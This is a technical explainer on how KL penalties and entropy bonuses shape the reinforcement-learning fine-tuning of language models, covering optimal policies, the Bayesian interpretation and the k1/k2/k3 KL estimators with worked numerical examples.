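# Entropy bonuses and KL penalties in the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

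## What do a KL penalty and an entropy bonus do?

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus are two terms that developers add to the objective when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning (RL). The KL penalty lowers the objective as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a saved reference model, usually a copy of the model from before RL. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The entropy bonus raises the objective when the model spreads its probability over many options. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert reports that most implementations still used the KL penalty in 2026. The entropy bonus is older and comes from RL on small test problems and video games. The two terms overlap because a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus.

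### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In RL, a policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

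In each round of training, the model samples responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes well-rewarded responses more likely. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest version, the REINFORCE family of algorithms. REINFORCE moves the weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of what the model sampled, in proportion to the reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the model's expected reward, makes the update less noisy without biasing it. The difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better the response did than usual. A response that scores 0.8 therefore becomes less likely if the model averages 0.9. The update has no term for how far the model has moved from its state before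 training, or for how many different answers it can still give.

PPO and GRPO are the algorithms most often used for this step in language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from π_old, the policy that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under π_old, and then clips that ratio. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1 + ε, and for a token with a negative advantage, it stops rising once the ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is typically 0.2. PPO also trains a second network to predict expected rewards and uses its predictions to compute the advantages.

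*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without that second network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in the two right answers gets an advantage of +1 and every token in the two wrong ones gets −1.

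The rewards come from two kinds of source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The source matters for the KL penalty because a policy that maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for including the penalty in RLHF. A checking program leaves less room for such exploitation, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts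 from the fact that verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. The reward source does not determine the algorithm. GRPO was first used with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards.

### Entropy and KL divergence on three tokens

The entropy of a policy is the average of −log π under the policy itself:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one option has probability 1 and highest when all options are equally likely.

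KL divergence compares two distributions, and the order matters. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio over what the policy samples, and forward KL averages it over what the reference model samples:

Reverse: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Forward: KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(a) log [π_ref(a) / π(a)]

Suppose that only three tokens can come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The reverse KL is

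0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) = 0.2262 − 0.0693 − 0.0347 = 0.122 nats.

The forward KL of the same pair is 0.171 nats, and the entropy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.39. Comparing a few other policies with the same reference shows what affects each quantity.

| Policy | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the reference itself | 0.802 | 0 | 0 |
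| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), sharpened | 0.394 | 0.122 | 0.171 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), sharpened on the rarest token | 0.394 | 1.776 | 1.905 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0), one token dropped | 0.325 | 0.157 | infinite |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), uniform | 1.099 | 0.324 | 0.297 |

The two directions of KL give very different values for the policy that drops a token. Its forward KL is infinite because the reference model sometimes produces a token that the policy never will. Its reverse KL is only 0.157 because the average is taken over the policy's own samples, which never include that token. Reverse KL grows large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little. The usual penalty is reverse KL, which, as Lambert explains, developers can estimate by sampling text from the policy and scoring the same tokens under the reference model.

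A small divergence at each token can add up to a large one over a whole response, because the response's divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A gap of 0.122 nats at every position comes to about 12 nats over a hundred tokens, and real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### The objective, and the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

With both terms in place, training maximises

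E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + α·H(π)

where E[r] is the expected reward over prompts and sampled responses, and the coefficients β and α, zero or larger, set how much each term counts.

If the first of the three tokens in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, moving from the reference to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) raises the expected reward by 0.2. A KL penalty with β = 1 subtracts 0.122 from that gain, so the objective still rises. With β = 2 the penalty is 0.244, and the objective falls. An entropy bonus with α = 0.5 and no KL penalty also makes the objective fall slightly, because the drop in entropy reduces the bonus by 0.204.

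If the third token earns the reward instead and the policy moves to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the expected reward rises by 0.8. The entropy bonus falls by the same 0.204 as before, because entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which token is most likely. The KL penalty with β = 1 subtracts 1.776, more than twice the gain in reward, because the policy has become confident in a token to which the reference model gave a low probability.

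The algebra behind this takes two lines. By definition the reverse KL is the policy's average of log π − log π_ref, and the average of log π is −H(π). Hence

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref]

where E_π is the average over the policy's own samples. For the sharpened policy the right-hand side is 0.394 − 0.517, which gives back −0.122 up to rounding. So a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a second term, a pull towards whatever the reference model finds likely. Substituting this into the objective gives

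E[r] + β·E_π[log π_ref] + (α + β)·H(π)

A developer who sets α to zero and keeps the KL penalty is still paying for entropy, at the rate β.

Taking the pieces one at a time, with no reward at all, makes their separate effects plain. The pull towards the reference model's likely tokens, alone, is greatest when the policy puts everything on the first token, so it produces a policy with no randomness left. The entropy bonus alone produces the uniform policy. In equal measure they produce the reference distribution exactly, since only there is the KL zero. (With a reward added, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted towards high-reward answers.)

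A policy that only maximised entropy would choose every token with equal probability and produce noise. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that policy's entropy would be about 10.8 nats per token. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an entropy term as a special case of a relative-entropy (KL) term in which the reference policy is the maximum-entropy distribution. Over n options, KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π), so adding an entropy bonus amounts to penalising divergence from the uniform policy.

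This is why an entropy bonus does not by itself keep a model near its starting point. In the table, the uniform policy is further from the reference than the sharpened one, at 0.324 nats against 0.122. An entropy bonus resists sharpening, so where RL mostly sharpens a model, the bonus may keep the policy closer to the reference than it would otherwise be. This is a side effect, however, and a strong enough bonus has the opposite effect. A KL penalty, in turn, does not reward high entropy in itself. If the reference model is nearly certain of the next token, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty pulls the policy towards an entropy of about 0.11 nats.

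### The reference model and the old policy

Like the KL penalty, PPO's clipping keeps the policy close to another policy, so the two are easy to confuse. Clipping uses the old policy, the snapshot that generated the current batch, which changes as training proceeds. The GRPO procedure in *DeepSeekMath* sets the KL penalty's reference model equal to the policy at the start of a long round of training, then keeps it fixed for the rest of the round. Before each batch in the round, the procedure copies the current policy into the old policy. It then generates responses with the old policy and updates the current policy one or more times. Many runs consist of a single round, so their reference model never changes.

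Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy in each batch, but it doesn't limit the total change over many batches. Suppose a token starts with probability 0.2 and earns a positive advantage in every batch, with ε set to 0.2. The first batch gives no incentive to raise the probability above 0.24, and the second gives none to raise it above 0.288. If every batch reaches its limit, the probability is 0.86 after eight batches, and the policy is far from the reference model. A KL penalty towards the reference model grows with this total distance.

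PPO does not strictly bound even a single step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive in PPO's objective to change the policy further, but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), explicitly constrains each update to keep the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed value.

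Some KL penalties measure distance from the old policy instead of a reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested this kind of penalty as an alternative to clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because one task went very badly. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the various KL penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. These results are good evidence for limiting the size of each step. They don't show whether a penalty towards a reference model helps, because these small networks started from random behaviour and had no earlier skills to keep.

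Papers use the symbol β for different weights. Schulman and colleagues use it for the weight on distance from the old policy, as does *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), while Mnih and colleagues use it for the weight on entropy. The quickest way to tell what a formula does is to check which policy appears with π in the KL.

PPO's clipped objective, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus can be used together. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to plant errors in mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They used all three methods on both models, with the KL penalty keeping each model close to its initial pretrained version. The KL penalty and entropy bonus were meant to stabilise the contest between the two models.

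### Where the two terms come from

Entropy terms are almost as old as policy-gradient methods. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of REINFORCE to search for the maxima of several test functions. A variant that also maximised entropy did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks. Mnih and colleagues brought the idea into deep RL, training neural networks to play Atari games. They added the policy's entropy to the objective and found that it improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a mediocre course of action. The 2021 survey fairly describes this as an informal observation, since the bonus came into common use more through practical experience than through controlled tests.

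The penalty towards a pretrained model came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on data, froze a copy as the prior and used RL to train a second copy to maximise reward minus KL. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, credits this paper with KL control for dialogue agents, but the *Sequence Tutor* experiments were on melodies and text encodings of molecules. When Jaques and colleagues added only the prior's log-probability to the reward, the method learned a deterministic policy, which is of little use for composing varied tunes. They restored the randomness by also subtracting the policy's own log-probability, which turns the sum into a KL penalty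 by the identity above.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a reward model learned from their choices. PPO then trained the policy on the reward minus β·log(π/π_ref), with β either constant or adjusted by a feedback rule. With 5,000 comparisons, human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

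Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty for several purposes. It "plays the role of an entropy bonus", in their words, and it keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. When the model had to continue a passage in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task, because human judges assessed only the style, such as how positive or vividly descriptive the text was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

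## What policy does the regularised objective aim for?

With a KL penalty, the objective has exactly one best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The size of β determines how accurate this policy is, and on hard problems its accuracy can be surprisingly low.

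### Deriving the optimal policy

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. With a KL penalty and no entropy bonus, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) summed to 1 over all responses. In general it does not, so call its sum Z and divide by it:

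π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z·π*(y) back into the objective gives the identity that Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*:

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when π = π*. The identity also implies that a policy with a smaller divergence from π* has a higher objective. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), even for a network that cannot represent π* exactly.

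*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus in its appendix. It sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and finds that log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant. The objective is strictly concave, so this solution is the only maximum.

For any two responses, the formula implies

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

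Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β. A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

In the earlier three-token example, the reference model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 for the first token and 0 for the others, and β = 1, the optimal policy is (0.864, 0.091, 0.045), with an objective of 0.790. The sharpened policy (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) reaches 0.778. The difference of 0.012 is the KL divergence of the sharpened policy from the optimal one. If the reward of 1 is for the third token instead, the optimal policy raises that token's probability only from 0.1 to 0.232.

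### A problem the reference model solves 1% of the time

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as in RLVR, and let p be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. Every right answer gets the same extra weight, e^(1/β), so the optimal policy's success rate is

p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e^(1/β). A reference model that is right 1% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 99.

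| β | Odds multiplied by | Success rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 22% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| towards 0 | no limit | towards 100% | towards 4.61 |

At β = 1, the policy that maximises the regularised objective still fails more than 97% of the time. Perfect training would produce this failure rate, though a developer who saw it might suspect a bug.

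The reason is the KL penalty. Of the policies that are always right, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model is the reference model conditioned on success. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each right answer by 100 and removes the wrong ones. The log-ratio is then ln 100 for every answer the policy can produce, so the divergence is also ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At β = 1, the penalty would be about 4.6, while the reward would rise by 0.99.

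The same β can lead to very different success rates on different problems. With β = 0.3, the optimum is right 22% of the time on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, but 97% of the time on one that it solves half the time. Dymetman starts with a target success rate and calculates β from it. For the optimum to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Starting from 1%, the same formula gives 0.15. He argues that a target success rate is easier to interpret than β, although calculating β from it requires an estimate of how often the reference model succeeds.

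A different objective can change how much the policy improves on easy and hard problems. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expected reward with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The optimum keeps its exponential form, but β becomes β / (k(1 − s)^(k−1)), where s is the optimal policy's own success rate on that problem. Solving the resulting equation for k = 4 and β = 0.3 gives a success rate of about 34% on the 1% problem, compared with 22% under expected reward, and about 64% on the 50% problem, compared with 97%. Once a policy usually solves a problem within four tries, a higher success rate on a single try adds little to pass@4, so the KL penalty has more influence.

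### What the optimum keeps from the reference model

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero however large its reward. Any policy that could produce such a response would have an infinite KL penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly says that, in the limit as β goes to zero, the distribution is concentrated on the highest-reward responses among those with nonzero probability under the reference model.

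Language models normally give every token some probability, but at ordinary values of β, a very low probability has much the same effect as zero. If the reference model finds the right answer once in a billion tries, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 finds it about once in 45,000. For the optimal policy to find it half the time, β would have to fall to about 0.048.

Under pass/fail reward, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities are the same at every β. As β goes to zero, the probability of wrong answers also goes to zero. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. In his example, a reference model gives five responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are right. The filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. One can draw from the filtered model by sampling the reference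 model and discarding wrong answers, though this takes an average of 100 samples per right answer if the reference model is right 1% of the time.

Of all the policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, ln(1/p). In the five-response example that is 0.69 nats. A policy that gives the first response every time is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30 nats. When β is zero, the two policies tie, because both earn an expected reward of 1. When β is positive, the filtered model scores higher. In theory, then, even a tiny KL penalty preserves the variety of right answers, which the objective without a penalty does not guarantee.

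### The Bayesian reading

Filtering for right answers conditions a probability distribution on new information. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, extended this idea to any reward. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the resulting posterior.

The derivation treats "this response is good" as an event with probability exp(r(y)), which requires rewards of zero or below. Rewards with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this requirement, because subtracting a constant leaves the optimum unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each response, given that it is good, as π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / Z, which is the optimal policy at β = 1. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the reference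 model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.5, the factor multiplying π_ref(y) is exp(r(y)/β) = exp(r(y))², the probability that two independent judges would both find the text inoffensive.

On this view, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the desired behaviour. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal policy produces only the text or texts with the highest reward, even with better exploration or a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. They also question whether RL is the right framework, because methods that minimise a divergence without RL also work well, whereas RL without the penalty degenerates. Korbak's (2023) thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, continues the argument and presents RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

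The equivalence is a mathematical fact, but the case against plain reward maximisation also depends on what the model is for. If a prompt has one best answer, the developer may want a policy that always gives it, and a developer who wants varied answers could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that in translation or summarisation people may care only about the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

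The Bayesian reading has the practical advantage of separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) approximated π* without training the language model. The method ran several attempts at a task in parallel, used a small trained network to predict each attempt's reward, and at intervals dropped unpromising attempts and copied promising ones. In simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, it did better than prompting alone and, with enough computation, better than GRPO. These scores are evidence that π* is a useful target, but the method can return just the best attempt, so they are not evidence that the samples follow π* closely.

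The Bayesian reading describes a trained model only if training reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent, in which case even perfect training yields only the nearest available policy. The reading also covers only the end point of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

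### Why reverse KL cannot target the filtered model

Dymetman shows that training a policy by directly minimising its reverse KL divergence from the filtered model fails, even if the filtered model is the ideal for pass/fail tasks. The filtered model gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite for any policy that could ever produce one, which includes practically every language model. It is infinite whether the policy is right 1% or 99.9% of the time, so it gives training no signal for improving the policy.

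The forward KL, averaged here over the filtered model's samples, is finite for any policy that gives every right answer some probability. Training can minimise it, but this requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to it, and these take a lot of compute to get when right answers are rare.

The KL-penalised objective avoids the infinity because π* gives wrong answers some probability whenever β is positive. Lowering β brings π* closer to the filtered model, but it may not bring the trained policy closer. Under this objective, policy A scores higher than policy B if its success rate is higher by more than β times its extra divergence from the reference. As β shrinks, a small gain in success rate therefore outweighs almost any distortion in the mix of right answers.

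Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on the five responses above. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in the filtered model's proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on the third response. Calculating the two divergences shows that the second policy has the higher objective once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both, but Dymetman argues that the network usually cannot represent it. Reproducing its proportions means coordinating the probabilities at every point where responses diverge, whereas concentrating on one right answer takes only a high probability for each of its tokens.

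He tested the argument on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, counting a sequence as correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy could use only the previous token to choose the next, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model's entropy was about 2.0 nats, while the trained policy's fell to 0.04 nats at the smallest β.

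The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in a large model, which can look back at earlier tokens. The best policy under the forward divergence stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it was right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. When Dymetman let the policy use both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, training at small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depends on the path of training as well as the limits of the network.

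### The optimum with an entropy bonus

Adding an entropy bonus changes the formula in two places. With both terms, the objective is E[r] + β·E_π[log π_ref] + (α + β)·H(π), and the same steps as before, with α + β in front of the logarithm, give

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

where ∝ means "proportional to". The exponent on the reference model is below 1 whenever α is positive, which flattens the reference distribution. With α = β and no reward, the reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.523, 0.279, 0.198). The reward is also divided by a larger number, so differences in reward count for less.

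Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this optimum in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, using a single symbol for the total weight on entropy, which is α + β here. They compare the effect to temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is. The combined optimum is the KL-only optimum raised to the power β/(α+β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of (α+β)/β to whole responses, which keeps them in the same order of probability. The usual temperature setting can change that order because it acts on one token at a time.

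Experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO) suggest that trained models move in the direction the formula predicts. DPO rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward as r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Z cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can train the policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) varied the weight on entropy while training a 7-billion-parameter model. With the standard weight, which corresponds to α = 0, the trained model's entropy was 1.32. Raising the weight by 20% increased it to 1.72, and lowering the weight by 20%, equivalent to a negative entropy bonus, reduced it to 0.98.

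With β = 0 and a positive α, the exponent on the reference model is zero, so the reference has no effect on the optimum. The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), so all responses with the same reward are equally likely, whether they are fluent prose or random characters. Suppose that exactly one ten-token response is right, and that the model uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A ten-token response drawn uniformly at random is the right one with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷, and α has to be below about 0.009 for the optimum to be right half the time. With a KL penalty and a reference model that is right 1% of the time, a β of 0.22 is enough. But a run with only an entropy bonus still starts from the pretrained model, and may stop while the policy is still close to that model.

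## How is the KL penalty estimated, and where does it enter the update?

Training moves towards the optimal policy π* only if its updates follow the gradient of the true KL divergence. Developers cannot compute that divergence exactly for whole responses, so they estimate it from sampled text. They then either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which training minimises. The gradient depends on both the estimator and where it is applied. One popular combination penalises forward KL instead of reverse KL, and another adds only noise to the gradient.

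### Three estimators of the divergence

The reverse KL is an average over every response the policy could write. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over, so developers estimate the average from a sample of responses.

Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), a blog post by the first author of the PPO paper, is the usual source for three estimators known as k1, k2 and k3. For a token sampled from the policy, let u = π_ref/π, the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Then

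k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of reverse KL, so its average over the policy's samples is exactly the KL divergence. This makes it an unbiased estimator. k3 is unbiased too, because the average of u under the policy is Σ π·(π_ref/π) = 1, and the extra u − 1 therefore averages to zero. The extra term usually reduces the noise, since u − 1 is high when −log u is low. It also keeps k3 from going negative, because log u never exceeds u − 1. k2 is biased, but it is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar.

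Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true reverse KL is then 0.311 nats.

| Estimator | Value on first token | Value on second token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.405 | 1.386 | 0.311 | 0.878 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.636 | 0.311 | 0.265 |

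k1 is negative whenever the reference model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. Even an average over several samples can be negative, although a KL divergence never is, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out. GRPO uses k3, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its lower variance and its non-negative values as the reasons.

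k3 is not always the less noisy of the two. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 and the reference model gives each 0.5, the true KL is 0.64 nats. On the rare first token, u is 50 and k3 is 45. The standard deviation of k3 is then about 4.5, compared with 0.46 for k1.

This problem gets worse when a developer applies k3 to a whole response at once. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) deals with language models that fill in a response over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, and its method compares approximate log-probabilities for entire responses. If the reference model's log-probability is 10 nats higher than the policy's, k3 is about 22,000, while k2 is 50. The method uses k2 for this reason, and the choice was crucial for stable learning when the researchers compared all three estimators on Sudoku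 puzzles.

A developer can also reduce the noise by taking an exact average over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. *Better Estimation* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator of this general kind. The result is still an estimate because the text before each position is randomly sampled.

### An unbiased value can have a biased gradient

Changing the model's weights affects the KL divergence in two ways. It changes how often the policy produces each response, and it changes the log-ratio for any given response. If k(y) is an unbiased estimator, the product rule gives

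∇KL = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇k(y)

Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this is

∇KL = E_π[k ∇log π] + E_π[∇k]

E_π[k ∇log π] is the score-function term, and E_π[∇k] is the path-wise term. Training uses only one of them, depending on where the developer puts the estimate. If the program subtracts β·k from the reward, it treats k as a fixed number and multiplies ∇log π by it, as REINFORCE does with any reward, which keeps only the score-function term. If the program adds β·k to the loss, it differentiates k while holding the sampled tokens fixed, which keeps only the path-wise term.

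For k1, the path-wise term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1: Σ π ∇log π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0. So k1 in the loss does not pull the policy towards the reference model on average, whatever the value of β. The score-function term is the entire gradient, so k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Ziegler and colleagues used k1 in the reward in 2019.

For k3, the derivative is (1 − u) ∇log π. The part without u averages to zero, which leaves

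E_π[∇k3] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so it follows the gradient of the forward KL at each token, even though k3 is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. If the developer puts k3 in the reward instead, the expected gradient is the reverse KL's gradient minus the forward KL's.

k2 has a biased value, but its derivative is k1·∇log π, which averages to the correct gradient. The example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 shows the size of these differences. The table gives the expected derivative of each penalty with respect to the log-odds of the second token. The true value is 0.430, and a positive value means that the penalty makes the second token less likely.

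| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.430 | 0 | 0.430 |
| k2 | 0.211 | 0.430 | 0.641 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.300 | 0.430 |

In this example, k3 in the reward moves the policy in the right direction, but too weakly. In other cases, it can move the policy in the wrong direction. If the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the penalty should make that token more likely. But k3 subtracts 45β from the reward when the policy samples that token and only 0.19β when it samples the other, so the update makes the first token even less likely. k1 in the reward adds 3.9β when the policy samples the first token, which makes that token more likely, as intended.

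### Which policy k3 in the loss leads to

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, identified these errors in several open-source training programs and in the pseudocode of well-known papers, including GRPO's. They regard k3 in the loss as a bug, because its regularising effect comes entirely from the term u − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. If a developer multiplies u − 1 by a constant λ, the estimate is unbiased for every λ. In the loss, however, its expected gradient is λ times that of the forward KL. Doubling λ therefore doubles the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. (Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL, the opposite of the usual convention.)

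A developer may want forward KL for its own sake, but it leads to a different optimal policy. Tang and Munos give this as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ* − r(y))

where λ* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a pass/fail problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, treating each response as a single choice, the formula gives a success rate of 10% at β = 1 and 70% at β = 0.3. The corresponding rates under reverse KL are 2.7% and 22%. At β = 0.1 the order switches, with 90% under forward KL and 99.6% under reverse KL. Two runs with the same β can therefore differ greatly in how much they restrict the policy.

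In a response of many tokens, each token affects the text that follows and so the divergence at later positions. If a response opens in an unusual format, for example, the policy and the reference model may disagree more about everything after it. In the correct gradient, the weight on each token's ∇log π is the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response. A loss that adds up separate estimates for each token leaves out the later terms in that sum, so even k2, which gives the correct gradient for a single choice, gives only part of it for a sequence. With k3 in the loss, the result is the gradient of a forward KL at each position, averaged over text that the policy wrote. Tang and Munos point out that this is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

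Tang and Munos's experiments suggest that the errors matter most when the policy is far from the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics and compared k3 in the loss with a correct gradient. At β = 0.001, the two reached similar rewards for the same KL divergence. They suggest that this is because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policies are close. Using k1 in the loss worked worst, because the model reached a given reward only at a larger divergence.

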